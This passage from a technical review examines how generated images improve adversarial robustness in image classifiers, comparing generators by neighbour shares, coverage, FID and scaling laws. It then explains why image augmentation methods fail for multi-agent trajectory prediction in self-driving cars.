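For MixUp, the entropy of the three shares is 0.9593 × 0.042 + 0.0032 × 5.74 + 0.0375 × 3.28, or 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.18. The maximum is ln 3, or 1.10, when all three shares are equal. The entropy for the external photographs is almost that high, and DDPM's is the closest to the maximum among the generators.

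Rebuffi and colleagues suggest, as an initial explanation, that CutMix beats MixUp and Cutout because it has higher entropy. They add that image quality and correct labels also matter, but entropy measures neither. Entropy also doesn't show which set dominates. MixUp and the Gaussian blurs both score close to zero, although MixUp images stay very close to the training set and the blurs resemble nothing in it. Each raised robust accuracy by about 0.9 points. CutMix has lower entropy than BigGAN, but the network trained with CutMix was more robust (57.50% against 55.99%), though the training recipes differed.

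The results also depend on the choice of features. Gowal and colleagues repeated the test with Inception, the image-recognition network used to compute FID, and added two more transformations. In Inception's feature space, MixUp still has a training share of 90.34%, but Cutout's drops to 65.46% and CutMix's to 60.30%. RandAugment's training share is close to CutMix's, at 61.23%, and its test share is slightly larger (8.85% against 7.40%). Yet in the preprint, networks trained with RandAugment were more than three points less robust than those trained with CutMix. The neighbour test can be used to identify MixUp as too close to the originals, but not to rank the other transformations.

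### Coverage as a count of matched images

The neighbour shares show how close added images are to real ones, but not how many different real images they resemble. A generator could produce 10,000 convincing pictures of the same few horses. To measure coverage, Gowal and colleagues find each added image's closest neighbour within the test set alone, count how many different test images appear as neighbours, and divide by the number of added images. If the neighbours of six added images are a, a, b, c, c and c, coverage is 3/6, or 50%. They do the same with the training set.

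Even perfect samples don't cover 100% of the test images, because some test images have several samples as neighbours and others have none. When Gowal and colleagues used 10,000 real training images as the added set, they covered 52.27% of the test images. DDPM's 49.10% is close to this realistic ceiling. MixUp covers 90.43% of the training set, far above the ceiling, which would be expected if almost every blend lies next to the photograph that dominates it.

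Coverage of the test set doesn't detect copying. A generator that had memorised the training images would score the full 52%, and simple transformations all score about 45%, above BigGAN's 39%. Coverage is informative only alongside the neighbour shares, which would clearly show the copying.

### FID and the Inception Score

FID compares two clouds of points in Inception's feature space, one for real images and one for generated images. It summarises each cloud by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, which describes the cloud's spread and shape:

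FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, FID reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 scores 0.25, and so does one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The first generator's images are slightly wrong, while the second's are too alike. Because FID combines realism and diversity in one number, it can't show which is lacking.

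The Inception Score (IS) is an older measure, and higher is better. A set of images scores higher if Inception assigns each one confidently to a class and the set as a whole spreads over many classes. IS does not compare the images with real ones.

Gowal and colleagues point out that a generator could get almost perfect scores on both measures by memorising the training set. Its neighbour shares would then be 100% training, 0% test and 0% added. A generator that produces only part of the real distribution can also have a high IS, and they cite BigGAN as an example.

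The photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images have an FID of 2.80, slightly worse than the 2.57 of images from StyleGAN2, presumably because StyleGAN2 learned to imitate CIFAR-10 itself. But adding half a million of the photographs gave a WRN-28-10 a robust accuracy of 63.05%, compared with 58.17% for a million StyleGAN2 images. The network given the photographs trained for twice as long, which may account for some of the gap.

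Filtering generated images can also improve or worsen FID. In their preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues drew five million images from each generator and kept the 20% in each class that a classifier scored highest. This improved VDVAE's FID from 36.88 to 26.44, but worsened BigGAN's from 11.07 to 13.78 and DDPM's from 3.28 to 6.84. One plausible reason is that the filter removes unusual images as well as failed ones, which would help a generator with many failures but mostly reduce the variety of a good one.

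### Five generators compared

Gowal and colleagues report all these measures for each generator, alongside the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with a million of its images. The neighbour shares and coverage use Inception features. In this comparison, the images from BigGAN and VDVAE are filtered, but those from the DDPM are not.

| Generator | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour in added set | Coverage of test set | IS | FID | Robust accuracy |
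|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% | 3.64 | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% | 6.88 | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% | 9.73 | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% | 10.04 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% | 9.50 | 3.15 | 60.73% |

FID ranks the generators correctly except that it places StyleGAN2 ahead of DDPM. This error matters because the two differ by 2.56 points in robust accuracy, far more than the spread of about 0.4 points between repeated runs without generated data. IS does worse and ranks DDPM third. The added share and the coverage of the test set both rank all five generators correctly.

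This is less impressive than it looks, because the Gaussian fit, VDVAE and BigGAN differ by only 0.62 points in robust accuracy, and their order could partly be chance. The main results to explain are why StyleGAN2 is better than these three and why DDPM is better still. DDPM leads StyleGAN2 by only 0.8 points in coverage and by 3.1 in the added share.

None of the measures predicts the size of the gain. Going from the Gaussian fit to BigGAN reduces FID from 118 to 14 and triples coverage, but raises robust accuracy by only 0.62 points. Going from BigGAN to StyleGAN2 reduces the added share by 26 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.18 points, while going from StyleGAN2 to DDPM reduces the added share by only 3 points but raises robust accuracy by 2.56.

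FID predicts clean accuracy better than it predicts robust accuracy. Across all the proportions of original images that Gowal and colleagues tried, StyleGAN2 images raised the clean accuracy of these robust networks by up to 3.45 points, DDPM images by up to 2.05 and BigGAN images by up to 1.27, while VDVAE images gave no improvement. Their FID scores follow the same order. Perhaps FID reflects what helps on unperturbed images but not something else that matters under attack.

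Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 slightly memorised its training set, because its images are closest to a training image more often than to a test image (28.13% against 27.22%). With 10,000 samples, a difference that small can easily arise by chance, since its standard error is about 0.7 points. In LPIPS features, the gap for DDPM is much larger, at 31.20% against 26.39%. If such a gap is a sign of memorisation, DDPM shows it too, yet DDPM still gave the most robust network. Gowal and colleagues caution that distance in feature space is inaccurate and that these figures deserve some scepticism.

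To compare the generators' effects on robust overfitting, Rebuffi and colleagues also trained networks without weight averaging on images from BigGAN, VDVAE and DDPM. Only the DDPM images prevented the fall in robust accuracy after the learning rate dropped. This result is consistent with the neighbour test, but also with FID, on which DDPM scores best of the three.

Later tests by Wang and colleagues also gave mixed results. FID tracked robust accuracy within one diffusion model but not always between the class-conditional and unconditional versions. FID therefore seems reasonable for tuning one generator but unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

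### A distance that bounds robustness

The conditional Wasserstein distance, which compares real and generated images class by class, has a direct mathematical link to robust accuracy, unlike FID. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, credit the measure to *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* by Sehwag and colleagues (2022), which uses it to describe how well robustness transfers from one distribution to another.

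The link is easy to derive. For a fixed classifier, let r be the distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong, with r = 0 if it already misclassifies the image. Moving the image by some distance can change r by at most that distance. Now pair generated cats with real cats so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance for cats, and the average of r can't differ between generated and real cats by more than this. Averaging over the classes gives

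|average r on real images − average r on generated images| ≤ conditional Wasserstein distance

provided that both sets contain the classes in the same proportions and all labels are correct. If r averages 0.05 on generated images and the distance is 0.02, real images have an average r of at least 0.03, about the size of an 8/255 budget.

The bound concerns an average, so it doesn't guarantee any particular robust accuracy. For example, half of the real images could have an r of zero and the other half a large r. The bound is also compatible with the classifier described by Odunlami and colleagues, which is almost perfect on generated images and almost always wrong in a region the generator misses. If the real and generated distributions are very close, the misclassified real images lie right beside generated ones. The classifier labels those generated images correctly, but its r there is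 tiny, so it isn't robust on them.

This distance is hard to estimate from samples because even two photographs of similar cats differ by far more than 8/255 in some pixel. Sehwag and colleagues' practical measure, ARC, avoids matching images. It uses a classifier trained to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs them, and tracks the classifier's accuracy as the perturbation budget grows. If the real and generated images are close, a small budget reduces the classifier to guessing. ARC is the area under this accuracy curve, so a smaller area means a closer match. Unlike FID, ARC measures closeness in terms of the perturbations that matter for robustness.

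### Making the classes easier to tell apart

Under all these measures, the ideal added data would match the real distribution. Ouyang and colleagues ask whether data from a different distribution might train a better classifier, and propose measuring distinguishability, which is how far apart the classes are in the added data.

They use the Gaussian model from Schmidt and colleagues, in which real examples are centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. The synthetic examples have the same noise but are centred on m and −m. A linear classifier built from the real examples labels the synthetic ones, and the final classifier averages both kinds. Deng and colleagues analysed a final classifier trained on only the added examples, so including the real ones brings the theory closer to practice.

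When the synthetic pool is large, the result depends on the direction of m:

- If m is at right angles to μ, the synthetic examples teach the classifier nothing about the real classes, and clean error is at its worst.
- If m points in the same direction as μ, clean error is lowest.
- If m points in the direction of μ − ε, with ε subtracted from every coordinate, robust error is lowest. This assumes that every coordinate of μ is larger than ε.

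The subtraction accounts for an l∞ attacker's ability to shift each coordinate by ε against the correct class, which leaves only the remainder dependable. With μ = (1, 0.3) and ε = 0.2, the remainder is (0.8, 0.1), so a robust classifier should give the second coordinate one eighth the weight of the first instead of almost a third.

In both of the favourable directions, error falls further as the synthetic centres move outwards. Ouyang and colleagues also bound the number of synthetic examples needed. If m = cμ, an expected robust error of at most 0.1% requires no more than

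(288n / c) ε² √(d/n)

synthetic examples, where n is the number of real examples and d the number of dimensions. Doubling the distance between the classes halves this number.

In simulations repeated 50 times, ten real examples gave an average robust accuracy of 68.4%. At that sample size, synthetic examples alone gave 46.1% with c = 0.5, 65.6% with c = 1 and 76.0% with c = 1.5, so synthetic data with exaggerated classes was more useful than real data. With 100 real examples, the advantage of c = 1.5 was only about one point (83.4% against 82.4%).

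This seems to conflict with the example from Deng and colleagues, in which a pool with centres half as far out was at least as useful as the original source. They used a different data model and training rule, so both results can be true, but neither supports a general rule about distance between classes.

The result is also hard to apply to photographs. In the Gaussian model, the correct boundary depends only on the direction of the centres, so moving them apart loses no information. With photographs, the boundary also depends on ambiguous cases, such as a cat that looks like a dog, and exaggerated classes leave these out. BigGAN's images are very easy to classify, but training on them prepared a network poorly for real ones. Li and Spratling found that moderately harder training images improved robustness, which also suggests that exaggerating classes may not help.

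### Contrastive guidance

Ouyang and colleagues based a method for generating images, the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process, on distinguishability. They wanted each image to be more useful because, by their estimate, generating the 100 million DDPM images that Gowal and colleagues used takes more than 99 GPU days.

The method leaves the diffusion model's training unchanged and alters only how it generates images:

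1. Start with a batch of pure noise images.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the noise in each image.
3. Add to this estimate the gradient of a contrastive loss, multiplied by a strength λ.
4. Remove the adjusted noise estimate from the image, and repeat from the second step until the images are clean.

A contrastive loss compares images in the feature space of a network f. The basic version, InfoNCE, takes an image a, a partner p that should resemble it, and the other images k in the batch:

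loss = −log [ exp(f(a)·f(p)/τ) / Σ over k ≠ a of exp(f(a)·f(k)/τ) ]

Here τ controls how strongly the closest images count. The loss falls as a moves towards p and away from the rest of the batch. InfoNCE pushes a away from images of its own class as well as from other classes. A second version, hard negative mining, concentrates on the most similar images and corrects for the chance that they belong to the same class as a. In a simulation with two Gaussian classes, both versions still spread the examples of each class into a ring. A version that used the true class labels separated the classes better. Contrastive guidance can therefore increase diversity within a class as well as distance between classes, so a gain in robustness wouldn't show which of the two caused it.

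Ouyang and colleagues tested guidance on CIFAR-10 with DDPM and with DDIM, which samples faster from the same trained model. Each robust accuracy below is an average over three WRN-28-10 networks.

| Generated images | DDIM | DDIM with guidance | DDPM | DDPM with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29% | 56.60% | 56.30% | 56.18% |
| 200,000 | 57.83% | 58.24% | 58.28% | 58.62% |
| 1 million | 59.85% | 59.99% | 59.03% | 59.74% |

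Without generated images, the same network had a robust accuracy of 50.42%. Adding generated images therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and guidance changed the result by between −0.12 and +0.71 points. The standard deviations range from 0.06 to 0.28 points, so some of the gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Guidance slightly lowered robust accuracy for DDPM with 50,000 images, although Ouyang and colleagues state that it improves robust accuracy at every amount of data. The largest gain, with a million DDPM images, came with a 0.56-point drop in clean accuracy.

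The results on traffic signs are similar. Robust accuracy was 46.03% without added data, 56.01% with DDPM images and 56.27% with guided ones. On MNIST, guidance improved both clean and robust accuracy in most settings. Distinguishability may help a little, but nothing here suggests that it matters as much as a good generator.

### The origin of "realistic and diverse"

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) reduce these findings to a short rule in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, which introduces RobustTraj, a method for adversarially training models that forecast the movements of road users. They write that, according to the March 2021 preprint by Rebuffi and colleagues, the most important criterion for augmented data is that it should be "realistic and diverse".

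The requirement in the main text of that preprint is different: augmentations should be "more diverse and complement the training set". Realism isn't mentioned there, and Cao and colleagues don't include complementarity in their version.

The preprint's appendix is closer to Cao and colleagues' wording. Its coverage condition requires a diverse set of samples and includes the statement that "some of these samples should look like real images". The appendix also argues that when a network's capacity is limited, training has to focus on real images and the generator should match the real distribution as closely as possible. Any practical network has limited capacity, so Cao and colleagues had good reason to include realism.

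Their paraphrase is still stronger than the source. The appendix requires only some samples to be realistic, and it presents coverage as one of three conditions that are sufficient together. It says a good classifier is still possible when the coverage condition isn't met, although accuracy falls quickly as coverage drops. The preprint also presents the gain from the Gaussian blurs as evidence that diverse samples can help even when they don't come from the real distribution.

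Leaving out complementarity matters more. MixUp has a better FID than BigGAN (7.71 against 13.78) and a similar Inception Score (9.33 against 9.73), so its images are realistic and varied by the usual measures. Yet it helps little, and the neighbour test suggests this is because its images stay very close to the training images. In the later conference paper, Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for samples that are diverse, ideally come from the same distribution as the training set, and don't duplicate it. Duplication is also a risk in RobustTraj, which creates its extra examples by altering recorded trajectories. Cao and colleagues judge those examples by their effect on forecasting errors, which doesn't show how much the examples add to the recorded data.

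## How far more and better generated data can go

Better generators, larger sets of generated images and longer training helped raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 66% in 2021 to almost 74% in 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much further this can go. It fits a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data, and adds a term for the quality of the generated images. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data.

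### The scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They used three generators and varied the number of sampling steps to make seven datasets with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. The networks saw no original photographs and almost every generated image only once, which separated the benefit of new images from the effect of repeating old ones. After more than 200 training runs, they measured each network's TRADES loss on test images attacked with 40 PGD steps.

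With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and F for their FID, the fitted law is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 (1 + F)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. A higher FID, which means worse images, raises the floor and shrinks the second term, so adding more images of that quality helps less.

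The formula accurately predicted results on two held-out datasets, whose FIDs were 1.76 and 14.26, but it fitted the lowest-quality images poorly. A more complicated version, in which the benefit of extra data runs out sooner when quality is low, fits all seven datasets and leads to similar conclusions.

A second fitted line converts loss to accuracy:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The largest network they trained, a WRN-94-16, had 366 million parameters and processed 500 million images. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are:

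- Network size: 6.69 / 366,000,000^0.24 = 0.059
- Amount of data: 9.89 × 2.65^(−0.28) / 500,000,000^0.23 = 0.075
- Floor: 0.48 × 2.65^0.16 = 0.561

The total is 0.695, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of 73.6%. The network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. The match is partly luck, because the formula predicts accuracy under PGD, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack. The run also differed from those used to fit the law by repeating some of its 300 million distinct generated images and including one original photograph for every seven generated ones.

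### Larger networks, more images or better ones

The same constants show what each kind of improvement would be worth, starting from this network.

| Change | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Ten times the parameters | 75.5% |
| Ten times the images | 76.0% |
| Ten times both | 77.8% |
| Perfect images (FID 0), same network and number | 78.0% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 1.65 | 83.7% |
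| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 0 | 89.8% |

Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of images, so multiplying both by ten takes a hundred times as much compute. By this estimate, a perfect generator would help slightly more than that without increasing training compute. With poor images, at an FID of 14.26, even an unlimited network with unlimited data would reach only 70%.

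For good images, the law implies that extra compute should be split almost evenly between the network and the dataset. If the budget doubles, each should grow by about 40%. For the crudest images, a simpler fit implies that the same doubling should go toward a network about two thirds larger and only a fifth more images.

By this standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more than three times as many images. It reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

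### How firm is the plateau?

The 90% figure is a long extrapolation, since none of the datasets had an FID below 1.65 and no network exceeded 74% robust accuracy. It also depends on the formula. The more complicated version raises the floor for perfect images from 0.48 to 0.52, which lowers the plateau to about 87%.

Another weakness of the prediction for perfect data is that it relies on FID. Copies of the training photographs would also score close to zero, so the prediction only makes sense for new images. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), giving generated images artificial textures worsened their FID but made classifiers more robust to corruptions such as blur and noise. Those tests didn't involve adversarial attacks, so they are only a reason for caution about FID.

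The law was also fitted only to WideResNets. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, using a large vision transformer trained for 10,000 epochs on images that Wang and colleagues had generated. That is 1.3 points above the WRN-94-16, with about the same number of image presentations. A different architecture can evidently change the law's constants, but it is unknown whether it can also move the plateau, because this network is still 15 points below it.

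Changing a network after training has helped less than it first seemed to. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) reported in *MeanSparse* that blocking small deviations from the average in a trained network's internal signals raised the WRN-94-16 from 73.71% to 75.28% without new data. RobustBench lists the modified network at 73.10%, below the original, so a stronger attack seems to have removed the gain.

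### Perturbed images that change class

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the floor came from the attack. An attack might change an image so much that it no longer shows its original class, and then even people would misclassify it. They asked three members of their research group to classify the 2,629 perturbed test images that fooled their best network and to rate their confidence as low or high. The same people then classified the unperturbed versions, and GPT-4 classified the perturbed ones.

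Human participants were on average 25% less accurate on the perturbed images than on the clean ones. If they classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the perturbation had created what looked like an object of another class, and most participants made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

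Invalid images, which no longer look like their original class, limit what augmentation can achieve because the benchmark keeps the original label. If an attacker can make a photograph of a horse look like a dog within the 8/255 budget, a network that has learned from added examples what horses and dogs look like will tend to answer "dog", which counts as an error. Gowal and colleagues assume in their theory that this never happens. Better data can't resolve this conflict between appearance and label, but a smaller budget or a different definition of the attack could.

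The same problem can affect training. In one example, the ten-step attack used in training changed an image of a horse into one that people might see as either a horse or a dog, but the label remained "horse". Adding more images doesn't dilute such errors, because the attack perturbs the new images too. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from training as well as from the benchmark, but their evidence on training images is preliminary.

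A network could in principle exceed this limit by classifying an image that looks like a dog as a "horse", which the benchmark would count as correct. The study doesn't show how often this already happens, because participants saw only images that the network had misclassified.

Invalid images also explain only a minority of today's errors. Removing all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The network therefore trails people by about 17 points on images that still show their class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead links low robust accuracy to the very high dimensionality of the set of inputs that a network accepts as a given class.

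The close agreement between the human estimate and the plateau shouldn't be given too much weight, because the estimate comes from three members of the team that fitted the law and from attacks on a single network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that perturbations fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. If so, attacks on future, more robust networks may produce more invalid images and lower the human ceiling.

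Two other sources support the view that 8/255 is a large budget. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), people at a lecture who saw perturbed images with a short list of possible classes mostly agreed with the attacker's label, for example taking a house for a road. The test was informal, and the short list made agreement more likely. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a study in which people identified perturbed images more than 80% of the time at 8/255. This means the change is often visible, though not necessarily that people see another class.

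### Training-set size in pretrained models

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 pretrained models on ImageNet, with training sets ranging from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The models included ResNets, vision transformers, CLIP models (which learn from images paired with text) and DINOv2 models (which learn from images without labels).

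Their attacks don't use the model's gradients and have no perturbation budget. They fall into six groups:

- random changes in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a first set of geometric masks laid over the image
- a second, more adjustable set of masks
- objects cut out and placed on new backgrounds
- corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects

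The attack success rate is the share of images that the model classified correctly before the change but gets wrong after it. When training data and model size were fitted separately, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.16-point drop in the success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.39-point drop. But larger models tended to have larger training sets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the drop per tenfold increase was still 12.53 points for model size but only 0.46 points for data.

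Data may matter more than this joint fit suggests. Two CLIP models with the same architecture and data collection method had success rates of 27.1% when trained on 400 million images and 24.3% when trained on 2.5 billion. This 2.8-point improvement is close to what the separate fit predicts for data and several times what the joint fit predicts.

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful curation matters more than volume. Their main example is the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on 142 million curated images and had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. The best SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as many images from the web, were almost as robust. However, DINOv2 also uses a different training method, so the difference can't be credited to curation alone.

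Results for two CLIP models are more mixed. Attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time on average against a model trained on 2 billion images filtered for quality, and 24.3% against one trained on 2.5 billion less strictly selected images. The filtered data gave better protection against colour changes but worse protection against the heaviest mask, which fooled that model 87.7% of the time and the other 77.3%. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter had removed photographs of partly hidden objects, in which case curation can reduce coverage even as it improves average quality.

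None of these comparisons isolates the effect of generated data in adversarial training. The models were pretrained in different ways on mostly different datasets, and the attacks aren't the norm-bounded ones used on CIFAR-10.

### Choosing among generated images

If some generated images are more useful than others, a smaller pool might work as well as a large one. In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) rank images by dynamic uncertainty, which measures how much a network's confidence in the correct class fluctuates during training. They calculate the standard deviation of this confidence over ten epochs at a time, then average it over the whole run. For adversarial training, they measure confidence on the attacked images.

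This score requires training on every image first, which defeats the purpose when there are millions. Nieth and colleagues therefore calculated it for only 100,000 generated images and the CIFAR-10 originals. They estimated the score of every other generated image by averaging the scores of its nearest neighbours in a network's feature space. They used these estimates to select one million of two million images and trained a WRN-28-10. The balanced versions kept the classes in proportion. Frequency pruning uses a second score, based on both fast and slow changes in confidence.

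| How they chose the million images | Robust accuracy, l∞ | Robust accuracy, l2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.13% | 80.79% |
| Dynamic uncertainty | 62.29% | 80.89% |
| Dynamic uncertainty, balanced | 63.56% | 81.28% |
| Frequency pruning, balanced | – | 81.38% |

The best selection beat random choice by 0.4 points under l∞ and 0.6 under l2. Under l∞, ignoring class balance made the selection worse than random. All these networks trained for the same number of steps, so selecting images didn't make training faster. Wang and colleagues had reached 64.05% with the same architecture by using five million images without pruning. When the number of steps is fixed, using a larger pool seems a simpler way to improve robustness than selecting images carefully.

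Pruning the original training set can save time. Removing a quarter of CIFAR-10 by dynamic uncertainty made l2 training 1.73 times as fast and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.16 points. Under l∞, the same pruning lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points. Removing half the images this way gave 41.04% robust accuracy under l∞, compared with 44.93% when half were removed at random.

The estimated scores also fail when pruning is heavy. Removing half of a separate set of 50,000 generated images gave 48.52% robust accuracy when the images were chosen by their true scores, 45.37% when chosen at random and 42.11% when chosen by their estimated scores. *PUMA* (2024) likewise reports that removing difficult examples stops helping once the training set is large enough, and that removing easy ones doesn't work well in adversarial training either. These results suggest that nobody has yet found a reliable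 way to identify the most useful generated images in advance.

### Cost, other attacks and copied images

The amount of compute this approach needs is a serious objection. An ordinary training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 for an adversarial step, including 20 for the ten attack steps. They estimate that matching human performance on the benchmark would take about 10^30 operations even with perfect data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. Their best network used a little over 10^21 operations.

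With better planning, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best robustness using 20% less compute to train the network and 70% less to run it. They also calculate that a network half the recommended size needs only about 10% more training compute, because extra images make up for the lost parameters. These savings are useful but tiny compared with the billionfold increase in compute needed to reach human performance, so they call for more efficient training methods and architectures.

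Another objection is that most of the results concern a single norm and budget. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when the MultiRobustBench benchmark was used to test 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths, worst-case accuracy across them was below random guessing. Earlier, Huang and colleagues found that generated images could lower a network's robustness to l2 attacks when it was trained only against l∞ attacks.

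Generated images aren't tied to a norm, and they have improved both l∞ and l2 robustness when the network trains against the corresponding attack. Wu and colleagues, for example, reached 86.06% under the l2 budget of 0.5, but that result came from separate l2 training, so it doesn't show that one network can resist both kinds of attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends replacing the single figure with a curve that shows how accuracy falls as the budget grows. Such curves would also show how well networks do at smaller budgets, where perturbed images are more likely to keep their class.

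Bartoldson and colleagues' results weaken the last objection, that generators may copy their training images and so add little that is new. They trained one network on 300 million distinct generated images, each shown once, without any original photographs, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy. If those images had all been copies, training would have repeated each of the 50,000 originals about 6,000 times. Training on the originals alone gave a WRN-70-16 only about 60%, even with CutMix and weight averaging. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely, but a small share of copies could still go unnoticed, so checking for them requires comparing the generated images directly with the training images.

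## Why image augmentation does not carry over to multi-agent trajectories

Image augmentation relies on knowing the correct label after a large change to the input. A cropped photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and a blend of two images can take a blend of their labels. In trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting where road users will go from their recent movements, the label is a set of future positions that depends on exactly where everyone was a moment ago. Most image methods therefore produce traffic that couldn't happen or traffic paired with the wrong future positions.

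### The forecasting task

A self-driving car repeatedly forecasts the movements of nearby road users, called agents, and plans its path around those forecasts. The input X holds the positions of N agents at H past time steps, usually with a map. The target Y holds their positions at the next T steps. On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, the standard setting is H = 4 and T = 12 at two positions a second, so the model receives about two seconds of movement and forecasts the next six.

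A car approaching a junction may turn left or right, and its past often doesn't reveal which. Models therefore learn a probability distribution over futures, P(Y | X, map), and draw K different futures from it. The recording contains only the one that happened. The usual error measure is the average displacement error, or ADE, which for one agent is

ADE = min over k of (1/T) Σ over t ‖ŷₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yₜ‖

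where ŷₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the position at step t in the k-th forecast and yₜ the true position. If one forecast is 1.2 metres off on average and another 9 metres, the ADE with K = 2 is 1.2 metres. In RobustTraj, Cao and colleagues use K = 5, and call the result robust ADE when an attacker has altered the past positions. Taking the minimum is fair to a model that considers several plausible futures, but it also means that four absurd forecasts out of five cost nothing.

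### One car on an altered path

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack in which the attacker drives near a self-driving car, along a path that differs slightly from a normal one. The self-driving car tracks this path correctly but wrongly predicts where the attacker's car will go next.

Lanes in the datasets are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the centre of its lane can move about 1 metre to either side without leaving it. The usual perturbation budget therefore allows each recorded position to move by up to 1 metre. A budget of 0.5 metres makes the attack harder to notice. RobustTraj was tested with both budgets.

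Zhang and colleagues use PGD to search for the worst path, as in image attacks, but add limits on speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes. They set each limit three standard deviations from the dataset average. If a perturbation breaks a limit, they scale down the whole perturbation until it meets every limit.

Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the 1-metre attack raised ADE by 167% on average. On Apolloscape, another dataset of city driving, it raised ADE by 239%, and an attack with a budget of only 0.2 metres still raised it by 86%. In one case, a 0.5-metre attack made a car driving straight in the next lane appear to be changing lanes. The self-driving car's planner would have braked at 12 m/s², which is harder than its software allows in normal driving and risks a rear-end collision.

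An attacker can change only eight numbers in a trajectory of four past positions with two coordinates each, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. This may be why an attack that only queried the model did about as well as one that used its gradients. Accuracy on normal traffic was a poor guide to robustness. Trajectron++ was the most accurate of the three models without an attack, but on two of the three datasets it was not the most accurate under attack.

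### Blending, pasting and erasing

MixUp fails even at a simple T-junction. Suppose two cars approach along the same path. Six seconds later, both have moved 10 metres forward, but one is 15 metres to the left and the other is 15 metres to the right. Blending the two trajectories with equal weights cancels the sideways movements, which gives a car that drives straight into the junction and stops in the middle.

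An image label of 50% cat and 50% truck expresses uncertainty between two classes, but the average of two positions is just a third position. An engineer could keep the two recorded turns as alternatives, each with a probability of one half, but the model already learns this from the original recordings. Blending whole scenes is also a problem because averaging two street maps doesn't produce a street map, and there's no rule for matching the cyclists in one scene with the cars in another.

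CutMix fails differently. A car pasted from another scene may land on a pavement or inside another car. Software can check for both, but the recorded drivers still don't react to the pasted car. If it travels at 10 m/s, 10 metres ahead of a recorded car doing 15 m/s, the recorded car drives through it two seconds later. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in simulators that replay recorded traffic. Replayed drivers never give way to anything that wasn't in the recording, so they seem much more aggressive than real ones.

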